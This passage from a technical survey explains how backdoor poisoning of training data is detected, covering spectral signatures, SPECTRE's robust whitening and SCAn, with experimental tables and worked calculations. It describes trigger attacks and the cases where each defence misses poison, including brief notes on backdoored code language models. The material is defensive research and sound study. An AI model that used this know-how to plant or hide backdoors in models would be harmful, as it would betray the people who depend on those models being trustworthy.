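Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 images from another class, marked with a pixel, an X or an L and labelled as the target class. Poisoned images therefore made up 4.8% or 9.1% of that class. The team used a ResNet, a common type of image network, and took the representations from its second-to-last block of layers. Many of the later layers worked, but using this block removed the most poison on average.

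The experiments covered 18 combinations of classes and trigger, each with two amounts of poison. The method removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs. The table gives results for four of the combinations, including the one with the run that left the most poison. Its last column shows the rate at which a network trained on clean data assigns the triggered images to the target class.

| Poisoned images | Number added | Number left | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean network |
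|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes as birds | 250 | 57 | 74.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes as birds | 500 | 7 | 89.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars as cats | 250 | 24 | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars as cats | 500 | 0 | 92.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ships as frogs | 250 | 10 | 88.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Ships as frogs | 500 | 3 | 93.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horses as deer | 250 | 0 | 99.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horses as deer | 500 | 0 | 99.9% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

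In the worst case, the method removed 375 images from the bird class. Of these, 193 were poisoned, a recall of 77.2%, and the other 182 were genuine birds, 3.6% of the class. The 57 poisoned plane images that remained were too few to sustain the backdoor. Across all 36 runs, attack success after retraining was within 1.5 percentage points of the clean network's rate.

The method found poison more easily when the network had learned the trigger well, because the defence and the attack both depend on how strongly the network responds to the trigger. In the runs with 250 poisoned images, the method left at most one of them in the dataset whenever the attack's success rate was above 90%. It left between 1 and 57 in the six runs with weaker attacks.

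A second type of network, VGG, gave similar results. With 500 poisoned images, between 0 and 23 remained.

Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied class, "pets", which they made by merging cats and dogs. They added marked cars to this class, using four triggers and two amounts of poison. The method removed every poisoned car in all eight runs, and attack success fell from at least 89.8% to at most 0.3%. When they reversed the attack and labelled marked pets as cars, at most six poisoned images remained.

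This is encouraging, but cats and dogs are fairly similar. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one anonymous reviewer asked about classes with distinct subgroups, such as mammals that include bears, dogs and cats. The reviewer was still concerned after the reply, because the authors had not tested harmless outliers or tried to evade their own defence.

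### Guessing the amount of poison

The defender has to choose how many examples to remove. If they assume a class has 100 poisoned examples when it has 250, they remove 150, or 1.5 times their estimate, and leave at least 100 poisoned examples behind. They remove the top-scoring examples even if there is no poison, so the procedure cannot show that a dataset is clean. The CIFAR-10 experiments used the true amount of poison, which a real defender would not know.

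Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, call this assumption impractical. In experiments with models that summarize code, they removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the data instead. Many backdoors survived either way. Averaged over their attacks and settings, attack success after retraining was 78% when they removed 10% of the data and 67% when they removed 15%.

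*SCRUB-FL* (2026) sets the cut-off from the scores themselves. It flags examples that score well above their class average, so the number flagged can vary from class to class. But its published formula does not square the projection. Because the sign of v is arbitrary, the poisoned examples could receive the lowest scores instead of the highest, and the method would then miss them.

The algorithm also removes examples from every class, not just the target class. With an assumed 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in all. In the worst case above, 3,557 of these would be clean, about 7% of the original dataset. Accuracy on ordinary test images still rose slightly, from 92.3% to 92.6%.

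The same setting could remove a much larger share of the clean data elsewhere, including every example in a class of only 300. The clean examples that score highest are also unusual members of their class, and a model may need them to recognise rare cases. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that many features important for accuracy on new data occur in only a few training examples. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes cleaning data with the help of a few verified examples, therefore compares defences by how much data they discard as well as by how often the attack still succeeds.

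### When natural variation is greater

The top direction reveals poison only if the poison causes more variance than anything else in the class. Suppose the clean images in the five-image example differ more in brightness, with values of 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1. The variance is now 7.2 along brightness and still 4 along the sticker feature, so v points along brightness. Each clean image scores 9 and the poisoned image scores 0, so the defender would remove all the clean images before the poisoned one.

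The same comparison gives a rough minimum for the distance. If the clean examples vary little along D, the poison produces the top direction only when e(1 − e)|D|² is larger than the greatest natural variance. If that variance is σ², the groups must be more than 3.3σ apart at a 10% poison share, 4.6σ at 5% and 10σ at 1%. These distances are less than half of those in the sufficient condition, but rare poison must still differ greatly from the clean examples.

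The planes in the bird class were close to this limit. The greatest natural variance among the birds was about 285, and the gap between the 500 planes and the birds added about 384. If there had been 250 planes, equally far from the birds, they would have added only about 210. That may be why the method missed 57 of 250 planes but only 7 of 500, although the network's features would have differed between the two runs.

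Hayase and colleagues found a much steeper decline when they reran the method on CIFAR-10. They added a single coloured pixel to images of trucks, labelled those images as deer, and then removed 1.5 times as many images from the deer class as they had poisoned.

| Poisoned trucks | Number removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471 | 94% | 0.4% |
| 250 | 103 | 89% | 88% |
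| 125 | 0 | 63% | 83% |

In the last case, the defender would have discarded about 187 genuine deer images and ended up with a more effective backdoor. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause of the increase than the removal, which raised the poison share only from 2.4% to 2.5%. In four other pairs of classes where the method also removed none of 125 poisoned images, attack success fell in two and barely changed in two.

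The results varied widely between classes even with more poison. In nine other class pairs, the method removed between 195 and 491 of 500 poisoned images, and attack success fell below 5% in only three. In another, it removed 423, but the 77 left were enough for the attack to succeed 36% of the time. With a different trigger, a pattern of stripes added to the trucks, the method found only 19 of 500 poisoned images, and the backdoor was unaffected.

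These figures are far worse than the original ones, even though Hayase and colleagues modified their network to match the one from 2018. They were also promoting their own defence, but Khaddaj and colleagues, who include Mądry, one of the inventors of spectral signatures, had similar trouble. Khaddaj and colleagues reimplemented the method and tested it against four dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% or 5% of the whole dataset poisoned. After the clean-up, the retrained networks classified about 85% of ordinary images correctly. On images with the trigger, their accuracy was 78% in one case and between 13% and 31% in the other three, so most of the backdoors still worked. The near-perfect results from 2018 therefore seem to depend on details of the attack that a defender cannot choose.

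Natural subgroups create a related problem, because a small, distinctive subgroup of clean examples adds the same kind of term to the covariance as a group of poisoned ones, and the score can't distinguish them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every backdoor defence faces this difficulty, since a trigger is just another feature unless one makes assumptions about the data or the attack. To illustrate this, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures became more likely to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. A detector that flagged the pasted hats might also have to flag cats photographed in real hats.

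Conversely, poisoned examples without a common feature may not produce a strong direction. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports tests of spectral signatures on models that write code, using poisoned examples with no explicit trigger. The best F1 score was 0.34, even though 20% of the data was poisoned.

The score can miss a trigger even when its signal is present in the features. Hayase and colleagues plotted one attack in which the poisoned images were indistinguishable from the clean ones along the two directions of greatest variance. The poisoned images were visible along the directions that best separated the two groups, but the class as a whole varied much less along those directions. Whitening the class's features according to their natural variation would make such directions easier to find.

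## Removing natural variation before scoring

SPECTRE, a method by Hayase and colleagues, whitens a class's features before scoring them. Clean examples should then vary equally in every direction, so unusually large variance in any one direction suggests poison.

The defender again starts with representations from a network trained on the suspect data. For the suspect class, they then:

1. reduce each representation to k numbers, its positions along the k directions in which the class varies most;
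2. estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples, using estimators that a minority of outliers cannot distort much;
3. subtract that mean and whiten with that covariance;
4. give each example a quantum entropy (QUE) score, which combines its positions along several suspicious directions;
5. remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

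### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network computes two features. Among the clean examples, the first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the class and vary in the same way, but are shifted by 5 along the second feature. The shift raises the second feature's variance by 0.05 × 0.95 × 25 = 1.19, to 2.19. The direction of greatest variance is still along the first feature, where poisoned and clean examples look alike. The spectral score is therefore no better than guessing, although the groups are five standard deviations apart along the second feature.

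Whitening by the clean covariance divides the first feature by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The variances are now 1 and 2.19, so the top direction points along the second feature, which separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. An example in the middle of the poisoned group is 5 units from the clean average and scores 25, while clean examples score 1 on average. Whitening changes the direction used for scoring, but not how far apart the groups are relative to their natural spread.

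### Why ordinary whitening hides the poison

The defender does not know the clean covariance, and using the covariance of the whole class instead, poison included, would remove the extra variance that reveals the poison. In the example, the defender would divide the second feature by 1.48, the square root of 2.19. Both variances would then be 1, and there would be no top direction to find.

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) extends this argument to many dimensions. It constructs a case where the clean examples vary widely in every direction except one, and all the poisoned examples sit at a single point along that direction. Without whitening, the direction of greatest variance is almost perpendicular to the poison's direction. The poisoned examples project close to the clean average, so the filter removes only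 clean examples and the share of poison rises. With ordinary whitening, the variance is the same in every direction, so the filter's choice of top direction is effectively random. In 100 dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1% of the squared distance between the two groups.

Skipping whitening or using ordinary whitening did less harm when Hayase and colleagues ran SPECTRE on real features. They tested their pixel and stripe attacks, which used trucks labelled as deer, and clean-label attacks on the same class made with Turner and colleagues' method. The table shows how many poisoned images each version found.

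| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One stripe pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two stripe patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two stripe patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening often helped, and in the clean-label attack it was enough. A likely reason is that poisoned examples can be unusually far from the centre even when no single direction stands out. In the two-feature example, the average squared distance after ordinary whitening is 11.8 for poisoned examples and 1.5 for clean ones. But distance is a weak signal when there are many features. With 98 more features that contain no trace of the trigger, the averages would be about 110 and 99.5, and the squared distances of clean examples would have a standard deviation of about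 14.

### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

A defender with clean reference data could measure the covariance directly. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019), which introduced the QUE score, whitened CIFAR-10 images with the covariance of about 5,000 fresh ones. SPECTRE does not need such data because it uses robust statistics, which are methods for making estimates that a few bad values cannot ruin. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have an average of 22, but their median, a simple robust estimate, is 3.

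*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that an attacker can hide corruption from estimators that treat each feature separately, such as the per-feature median, by placing it in a direction that combines several features. Modern algorithms therefore examine how the features vary together.

SPECTRE uses an algorithm from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017). It first splits the class into two halves, pairs them off and subtracts one member of each pair from the other. This cancels the mean. Divided by √2, the differences between clean examples have the same covariance as the clean examples themselves. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

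1. Compute the covariance of the remaining differences.
2. Search the weighted sums of squares and products of features for the one that varies most, compared with how much it would vary if the data followed a normal distribution with that covariance.
3. If the excess is small, return the covariance. Otherwise, discard the differences with the most extreme values and start again.

The squares and products matter because a covariance is an average of them. As the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains, estimating the covariance therefore reduces to estimating the mean of a more complicated variable. In the two-feature example, a poisoned and a clean example differ by about 3.5 along the second feature after the division by √2. The square of that difference is about 12, while the squares for two clean examples average 1. Once it has the covariance,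 the algorithm whitens the examples and estimates their mean by filtering out outliers in a similar way.

The guarantee for this estimator assumes normally distributed clean data and needs roughly d²/e² examples, where d is the number of features and e is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. With 4,096 features and 5% poison, that is 6.7 billion examples, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000. Even after reducing the data to 100 dimensions, the guarantee needs 4 million. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, but they suggest that the experiments relied on the estimator doing much better than its guarantee.

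Reducing the number of dimensions also limits the effect of chance. If 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions came from a distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction, the measured variance along the top direction would still be about 3.6, which would hide the 2.19 in the example. In 100 dimensions, the measured variance along the top direction would be about 1.3.

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the complete filter and describe the result as the first theoretical justification for defences of this kind. The theorem assumes that clean and poisoned representations are both normally distributed and that the poisoned ones vary less than the clean ones in every direction. The two groups must also be at least a constant times √(log(1/e) + ξ) apart after whitening, where e is the initial poisoned fraction and ξ, which is below 1, bounds the variance of the poisoned group. With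 a large enough sample, the filter then reduces the poisoned fraction to at most a constant times e³, or any higher power of e if the groups are further apart.

Rare poison can meet this condition much more easily than the one for spectral signatures, in which the required distance grows with 1/√e. When the poison share e falls from 10% to 1%, that distance more than triples, while √(log(1/e)) grows by only about 40%. The theorem does not cover the experiments, because it requires even more examples than the covariance estimate does, and because Hayase and colleagues observed poisoned images that varied widely in some directions even after whitening.

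### Scoring several directions at once

Poisoned examples do not always share one direction. An attacker can divide them into groups with different triggers, and some attacks scatter them without being designed to. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) found in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* that images poisoned by WaNet, which slightly warps them, split up by source class in the network's features.

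Dong and colleagues describe two simple scores that fail in opposite situations. Position along the top direction can miss outliers that lie along another direction. Distance from the centre counts all directions equally, so it can miss a group that shares a direction but is not unusually far out overall. The QUE score is a compromise between them. In Hayase and colleagues' version, example i scores

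τᵢ = hᵢᵀQhᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

Here hᵢ is the whitened representation, S is the average of hhᵀ over the class, and ‖S‖ is the variance along the top direction. I is the identity matrix, which S would equal if the class were clean and the whitening perfect. The exponential is a matrix exponential, Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, and α is a setting, normally 4.

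The score is a weighted average of the example's squared positions along the principal directions of the whitened class. A direction with variance λ gets a weight proportional to exp(α(λ − 1)/(‖S‖ − 1)), so directions with higher variance count more. Suppose the variances are 3, 2, 1 and 1, and α = 4. The weights are then proportional to e⁴, e², 1 and 1, which normalise to about 85%, 12%, 2% and 2%. An example at 5 along the second direction and 0 along the others scores 2.9. Using only the top direction, it would score 0.

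At α = 0, every direction counts equally, so the score depends only on distance. As α grows without limit, only the top direction counts. The score's name comes from quantum entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. The weight matrix is the best trade-off between high variance and high entropy.

Hayase and colleagues compared the settings on three pixel attacks:

| Attack | Poisoned images missed, α = 0 | α = 4 | Top direction only |
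|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images, one pixel | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 250 images, two pixels | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 62 images, three pixels | 22 | 5 | 5 |

In the first attack, the poisoned images varied in many directions, and the top direction was 36 degrees away from the line between the two groups. In the third, the poison was so rare that only one direction was useful, and the distance score diluted it by including the others. A defender does not know which situation applies, so an intermediate setting is safer.

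### Choosing the dimensions and the class

No single value of k worked for every attack. If k is too small, the poison's direction may not be among those kept. If k is too large, the data include directions in which the clean examples have many extreme values, which distort the covariance estimate. One clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images required a k of at most 55, while a two-pixel attack with 31 poisoned images required at least 85.

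SPECTRE tries a range of values for k. For each value, it removes the suspects and computes the ordinary covariance of the remaining examples. It then uses that covariance to whiten the whole class, including the suspects, and averages the QUE scores. If the suspects were poison, the remaining examples give a nearly clean covariance, and the poison stands out strongly after whitening. SPECTRE keeps the k with the highest average score.

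Across the attacks compared, this rule found 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. Choosing k with knowledge of the poison would have raised these figures to 98.6% and 90.3%. Fixing k at 20 missed all the poison in at least one attack, and fixing it at 100 found only 4% in the worst case.

SPECTRE uses the same average to identify the target class. It runs the search on every class and picks the one with the highest result. It chose correctly for every attack Hayase and colleagues tested that had a success rate above 33%.

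Because SPECTRE cleans only one class, it discards less clean data. With an assumed 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images in total, while spectral signatures removes 3,750. But if SPECTRE picks the wrong class, all the poison stays in the training data. In one comparison in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), SPECTRE removed all the poison from one attack and none from five others. If an attack poisoned several classes at once, like the one Chen and colleagues used on MNIST, SPECTRE would still clean only one class.

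### Results against the earlier methods

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures and Activation Clustering. In some attacks, the attacker divided the poisoned truck images into two or three groups and gave each group a different pixel or stripe pattern. At test time, the attacker applied all the patterns together, which made a stronger trigger than any used in training. The clean-label attacks used deer images made harder to classify, either by small changes to the pixels or by a generative model that blended them with another class. The last three columns show how many poisoned images each method found.

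| Attack | Poisoned images | Success with no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 62% | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| One stripe pattern | 500 | 98% | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| One stripe pattern | 125 | 91% | 0 | 16 | 123 |
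| Clean-label, changed pixels | 250 | 93% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Clean-label, changed pixels | 125 | 84% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| Clean-label, generated | 250 | 58% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| Clean-label, generated | 125 | 68% | 28 | 20 | 125 |

After retraining, the 15 pixel and stripe attacks with at least 125 poisoned images succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%. Networks were not retrained after the clean-label attacks, but every poisoned image had been removed, so a retrained network would have had no examples from which to learn the backdoor.

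SPECTRE failed when the poison became rare enough. When 62 images were poisoned with a pixel or stripe, it found at least 57 of them. With 31 poisoned images, the results ranged from none to all, and with 15 it found none in any attack. But where SPECTRE missed most of the poison, the backdoor worked less than 6% of the time even without a defense.

The figures for Activation Clustering are harder to interpret. Hayase and colleagues gave the method an advantage by specifying which cluster contained more poison. However, they reduced the dimensions using PCA without whitening, whereas Chen and colleagues had used ICA, which whitens. They also removed a fixed number of images at random from the chosen cluster instead of removing all of it. If that cluster held half the class, a random sample would miss most of the poison even if all the poison was in that cluster. The low counts therefore do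 not show how well the original method would have separated the images.

The results were less consistent for nine other pairs of source and target classes. With a single pixel, SPECTRE found at least 493 of 500 poisoned images and at least 118 of 125 in every pair. With three pixels and 125 poisoned images, it found at least 108 in four pairs, but only 47, 27, 1, 0 and 0 in the rest. Some of those backdoors survived retraining. When the poisoned images were dogs labelled as cats, SPECTRE found one of 125, and the attack still succeeded 67% of the time. A backdoor could survive even with 500 poisoned images. When these were planes labelled as trucks, SPECTRE found 374, and the attack still succeeded 58% of the time.

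Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. Whitening cannot restore a difference that the features no longer contain. An earlier layer might still show it, but they left this open.

### Cost and what the defender must supply

Robust covariance estimation is the slowest step. *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* (2019) puts the running time of the original filter at d⁵ or more, where d is the number of dimensions, so doubling d multiplies the running time by at least 32. The paper's own algorithm takes about d^3.26, which grows about tenfold with each doubling. Hayase and colleagues kept the older approach but made it several orders of magnitude faster by not storing its largest matrix.

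Searching for k and the target class adds computation, because each combination needs its own run. Trying every k up to 100 in ten classes would take 1,000 runs. Even so, all the defences in the experiments took about 200 CPU-core hours in total, and training and retraining the networks took about 100 GPU hours. That is a modest amount of computing, but the images were small and there were only ten classes.

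The defender needs no clean data but must estimate the amount of poison, which SPECTRE uses to estimate the covariance and to decide how many examples to remove. In three pixel attacks, removing more than the true number of poisoned images made little difference to how many SPECTRE caught, so a moderate overestimate at that step mainly discards clean data. That test varied only the number removed, and the experiments otherwise used the true amount of poison. SPECTRE always picks a class and removes examples from it, so, like spectral signatures, it cannot show that a dataset is clean.

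Finally, the defender must be able to retrain from scratch on the filtered data. Wang and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. They adapted SPECTRE to filter out participants instead of individual examples, and trained a model on handwritten characters with 3% of participants malicious. Over 12,000 rounds, the attack's success rate still approached 100%, although more slowly than with the other defences they compared, because a little poison got past the filter in each round and the model kept learning from it.

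## Testing one class against the pattern of all classes

Activation Clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE look for poison in the features of one class at a time. A source-specific backdoor makes the poison harder to find, because the features of a poisoned image reflect its content as well as the trigger. Tang and colleagues plotted the target-class features of a road-sign network along their two directions of greatest variance. The poisoned and genuine images formed separate groups when the backdoor was ordinary, but they overlapped when it was source-specific.

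The detector SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) uses clean examples from many classes to estimate how much, and in which directions, members of a single class normally differ from one another. If a class fits that pattern much better as two groups than as one, it probably contains poisoned data.

### Identity and variation

SCAn treats the representation r of an example in class t as a sum:

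r = μₜ + ε

Here μₜ is the identity of the class, which all its members share, and ε is the variation that makes this example differ from the others. In face recognition, the identity includes features such as eye colour, while the variation comes from pose, expression and lighting. SCAn assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class. This is plausible for faces because most people smile and turn their heads in similar ways.

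A poisoned class has two identities, μ₁ for its genuine members and μ₂ for the poisoned ones, with the same variation around each. The two groups can overlap in a plot and still be far apart in a direction where members of one class hardly vary, as in the two-feature example used for SPECTRE. SPECTRE has to estimate the clean variances from the suspect class, whereas SCAn estimates them from a small set of clean, labelled images covering all the classes.

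### Estimating the shared variation

SCAn uses the clean set to estimate two covariance matrices, Sε for the variation within classes and Sμ for the differences between class identities. The average of a few images still contains some of their variation, so SCAn cannot treat each class's average as its identity. It instead uses expectation-maximisation, which estimates each class's identity and each image's variation from the current covariances, recalculates the covariances from those estimates, and repeats.

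With a single feature, the estimated identity of a class with m clean images is its average multiplied by mSμ / (mSμ + Sε). Suppose Sμ is 4, Sε is 8, and the class average is 3 above the average of all classes. The estimate is 1.5 with two images and 2.94 with 100, because averaging 100 images cancels out most of the chance variation.

### Splitting a class in two

SCAn then takes each class of the suspect training data and:

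1. assigns its examples to two groups at random;
2. estimates an identity for each group;
3. calculates v = Sε⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), the direction that best separates the groups relative to the shared variation;
4. reassigns each example according to its side of the midpoint along v;
5. repeats from the second step until the groups stop changing.

Apart from the way it estimates the identities, this is k-means after whitening with the shared covariance.

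SCAn measures how much the split improves the fit with a likelihood-ratio statistic, J. This is twice the logarithm of the probability of the data under two normal distributions divided by their probability under one. Since all the distributions have covariance Sε, J is also the amount by which the total squared distance to the centre, measured after whitening, falls when the class has two centres instead of one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, show that for a correct split this comes to

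J = (n₁n₂/N)d²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clean and poisoned examples, N is their total, and d is the distance between the two identities after whitening. If a class has 900 clean and 100 poisoned images and d is 5, J is 90 × 25 = 2,250.

A clean class of 1,000 images would score about 640, because splitting a normal distribution at its mean removes about 64% of its variance. It would score more if the split also fits chance patterns among many features. To exceed 640, the poisoned group must be 2.7 standard deviations from the clean one if 10% of the class is poisoned, and 8 if 1% is. The same rough calculation gave 4.4 and more than 13 for k-means after ordinary whitening. Knowing the clean covariance therefore reduces the separation needed, but that separation remains large when poison is rare.

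### Comparing the classes

The defender does not know in advance what a clean class should score, so SCAn compares each J with the others:

J* = |J − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the classes' scores from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. SCAn flags a class if its J* is above exp(2), or about 7.39. Tang and colleagues also rescale J before this step, but the rescaling is the same for every class, so it cancels out.

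Suppose six clean classes score 600, 620, 630, 640, 650 and 660, and a poisoned one scores 2,250. The median is 640 and the MAD is 20, so J* for the poisoned class is 1,610 / 29.7, or about 54. The highest value for a clean class is 1.3. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the poisoned class would be only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, because its own score inflates both.

The comparison needs several classes, most of them clean. With only two classes, both scores are equally far from the median, so J* is always 0.67 and SCAn can never flag either class. If an attack poisons every class, as Chen and colleagues' attack did on MNIST, SCAn has no clean majority to compare with.

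Flagging a class does not show which of its two groups is poisoned. In a version of SCAn that checks inputs at run time, Tang and colleagues treat the group with fewer of the known clean images as poisoned. A defender cleaning a training set could use the same rule.

### Results on source-specific backdoors

Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks with source-specific backdoors on GTSRB and 320 on CIFAR-10, and equal numbers with ordinary backdoors. GTSRB contains 39,209 images of German road signs in 43 classes. SCAn used 1,000 clean images for each dataset. The table gives each detector's false positive rate with its threshold set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes.

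| Dataset | Backdoor | Activation Clustering | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB | Source-specific | 77.5% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Source-specific | 21.1% | 0% |

These rates count classes, not training examples, so they do not show how many poisoned images a defender would remove from a flagged class. Each GTSRB network has 42 clean classes. Activation Clustering wrongly flagged about 33 of them per network, while SCAn wrongly flagged about one clean class in every 16 networks. The rates also come from thresholds chosen with knowledge of which classes were poisoned, and a real defender would not know this.

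The amounts of poison made detection easier. The GTSRB attacks used 800 poisoned images, and an average class has about 910 genuine ones, so poison often made up close to half of the target class, the share at which n₁n₂/N is largest. On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 poisoned images made up 17% of the target class.

With each of four triggers, SCAn also gave the target class by far the highest score on ImageNet and on MegaFace, a face dataset. Tang and colleagues report poisoning 2% of the training data in these tests too. If all those images had one label, they would outnumber the genuine members of an average ImageNet class by about 20 to 1, so these results provide little evidence about smaller attacks.

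An attacker who knows about SCAn might look for a trigger that keeps J* low. Tang and colleagues automated such a search on GTSRB, retraining the network after each change to the trigger. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two GPUs, J* had not fallen meaningfully.

### How much clean data SCAn needs

In the tests with four triggers, the clean set was 10% of the size of the dataset. When Tang and colleagues reduced it to 0.3%, SCAn could still distinguish the target class. On GTSRB, 0.3% is about 118 images, or fewer than three per class. SCAn can work with so few because it pools the variation of all classes, whereas three images would give a very poor estimate of the covariance of one class.

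SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of the supposedly clean set were poisoned. However, a defender could not easily check that the share of poisoned images was below that level.

Detecting attacks on several classes at once requires more clean data. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. A clean set of 18% was enough to handle 21 poisoned classes out of GTSRB's 43. If more than half the classes are poisoned, the median comes from a poisoned class, but such an attack is easier to notice and less effective. On ImageNet, poisoning that many classes reduced ordinary accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and attack success from 99.3% to 58.4%.

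### Do all classes vary in the same way?

The shared-variation assumption suits faces and road signs. Photos of every kind of road sign have a similar range of angles, weather and blur. The assumption fits general objects less well. A cat can curl up or stretch out, while a truck keeps its shape, so the two classes vary in different ways as well as by different amounts.

Even face data can violate the assumption. Tang and colleagues found that people with both baby and adult photographs in MegaFace had higher J* values than other clean classes, although still well below the poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues' mixed class of warning signs might cause the same problem.

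In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the assumption that all classes share the same covariance, using networks trained on ImageNet. They were studying how to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than poison, but a common method for that task makes the same assumption. For each class, they measured the relative difference between its variance and the shared variance, then averaged the squared difference over all directions and classes. The results were 0.26 and 0.24 for two networks and 0.05 for a third. The square roots of these figures give a typical difference of about half the shared variance in the first two networks and about a fifth in the third. The assumption can therefore hold reasonably well in one network and poorly in another, even on the same images.

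Differences of that size could cause errors in SCAn's results. If the clean class that scores 660 in the example had 1.5 times the shared variance, its J would be about 990 and its J* would be 11.8, so SCAn would flag it. If many classes differed that much, the MAD would grow and a poisoned class might no longer stand out. J also increases with the number of examples, so classes of unequal size have a similar effect.

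Scaling every representation to the same length reduced Müller and Hein's two larger figures to 0.12 and 0.15. This might help SCAn too, but they did not try it on poisoned data.

Ma and colleagues also object to the assumption of normal distributions. In their test, about 60% of features were not normally distributed. With enough data, such a test detects even harmless departures from normality, so this result alone does not show that SCAn will fail. Their attack experiments are stronger evidence. When the trigger varied from image to image, SCAn's F1 score for identifying poisoned GTSRB classes fell from 96.2% to 36.9%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are closer together in such attacks, which makes the groups harder to detect for a method that looks for two averages. Their own detector, Beatrix, which also uses products of features, scored 91.1%.

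### Later tests of SCAn

Other researchers have had mixed results with source-specific backdoors. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues counted individual examples and used as little poison as would still give a high attack success rate. SCAn found all of the poison on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10, possibly because GTSRB has more and smaller classes, so the same fraction of the dataset is a larger share of one class. But SPECTRE found all of the poison on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB, so poison share cannot be the whole explanation. With no poison in the data, SCAn still removed 2.4% of the CIFAR-10 images and 2.1% of the GTSRB images.

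In the same tests, Activation Clustering found 99.5% of the source-specific poison on GTSRB. This figure and the method's 77.5% false positive rate in Tang and colleagues' experiments measure different things. Tang and colleagues used the silhouette score to decide which classes were poisoned, and k-means can separate the poison even when a poisoned class's score is no higher than a clean class's.

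*PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested both steps of SCAn against source-specific poison, on GTSRB and on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. SCAn flagged about 96% of the poisoned classes and about 5% of the clean ones, but it was poor at separating poisoned images from genuine ones within the poisoned classes. On the ImageNet subset, it identified 65.1% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 34.5% of the genuine ones. On GTSRB, it identified 33.4% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 52.2% of the genuine ones, which is worse than choosing at random. The results were almost the same for an ordinary backdoor, even though SCAn found nearly all of that kind of poison in Qi, Xie and colleagues' tests. The problem may therefore lie in *PiDAn*'s implementation of SCAn rather than in source-specific attacks.

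In the most recent comparison, in *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave SCAn 30 clean images per class. It did not identify the class with source-specific poison on any of the three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet). The CIFAR-10 attack used 1,000 poisoned images, as did Tang and colleagues, who had reported no false positives at 95% recall. But the network was different, and SCAn had 300 clean images instead of 1,000. A fixed cut-off would also be a harder test than a threshold chosen afterwards. SCAn's success evidently depends on such details, and its original results are too optimistic a guide to other networks.

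### Comparing classes without a shared covariance

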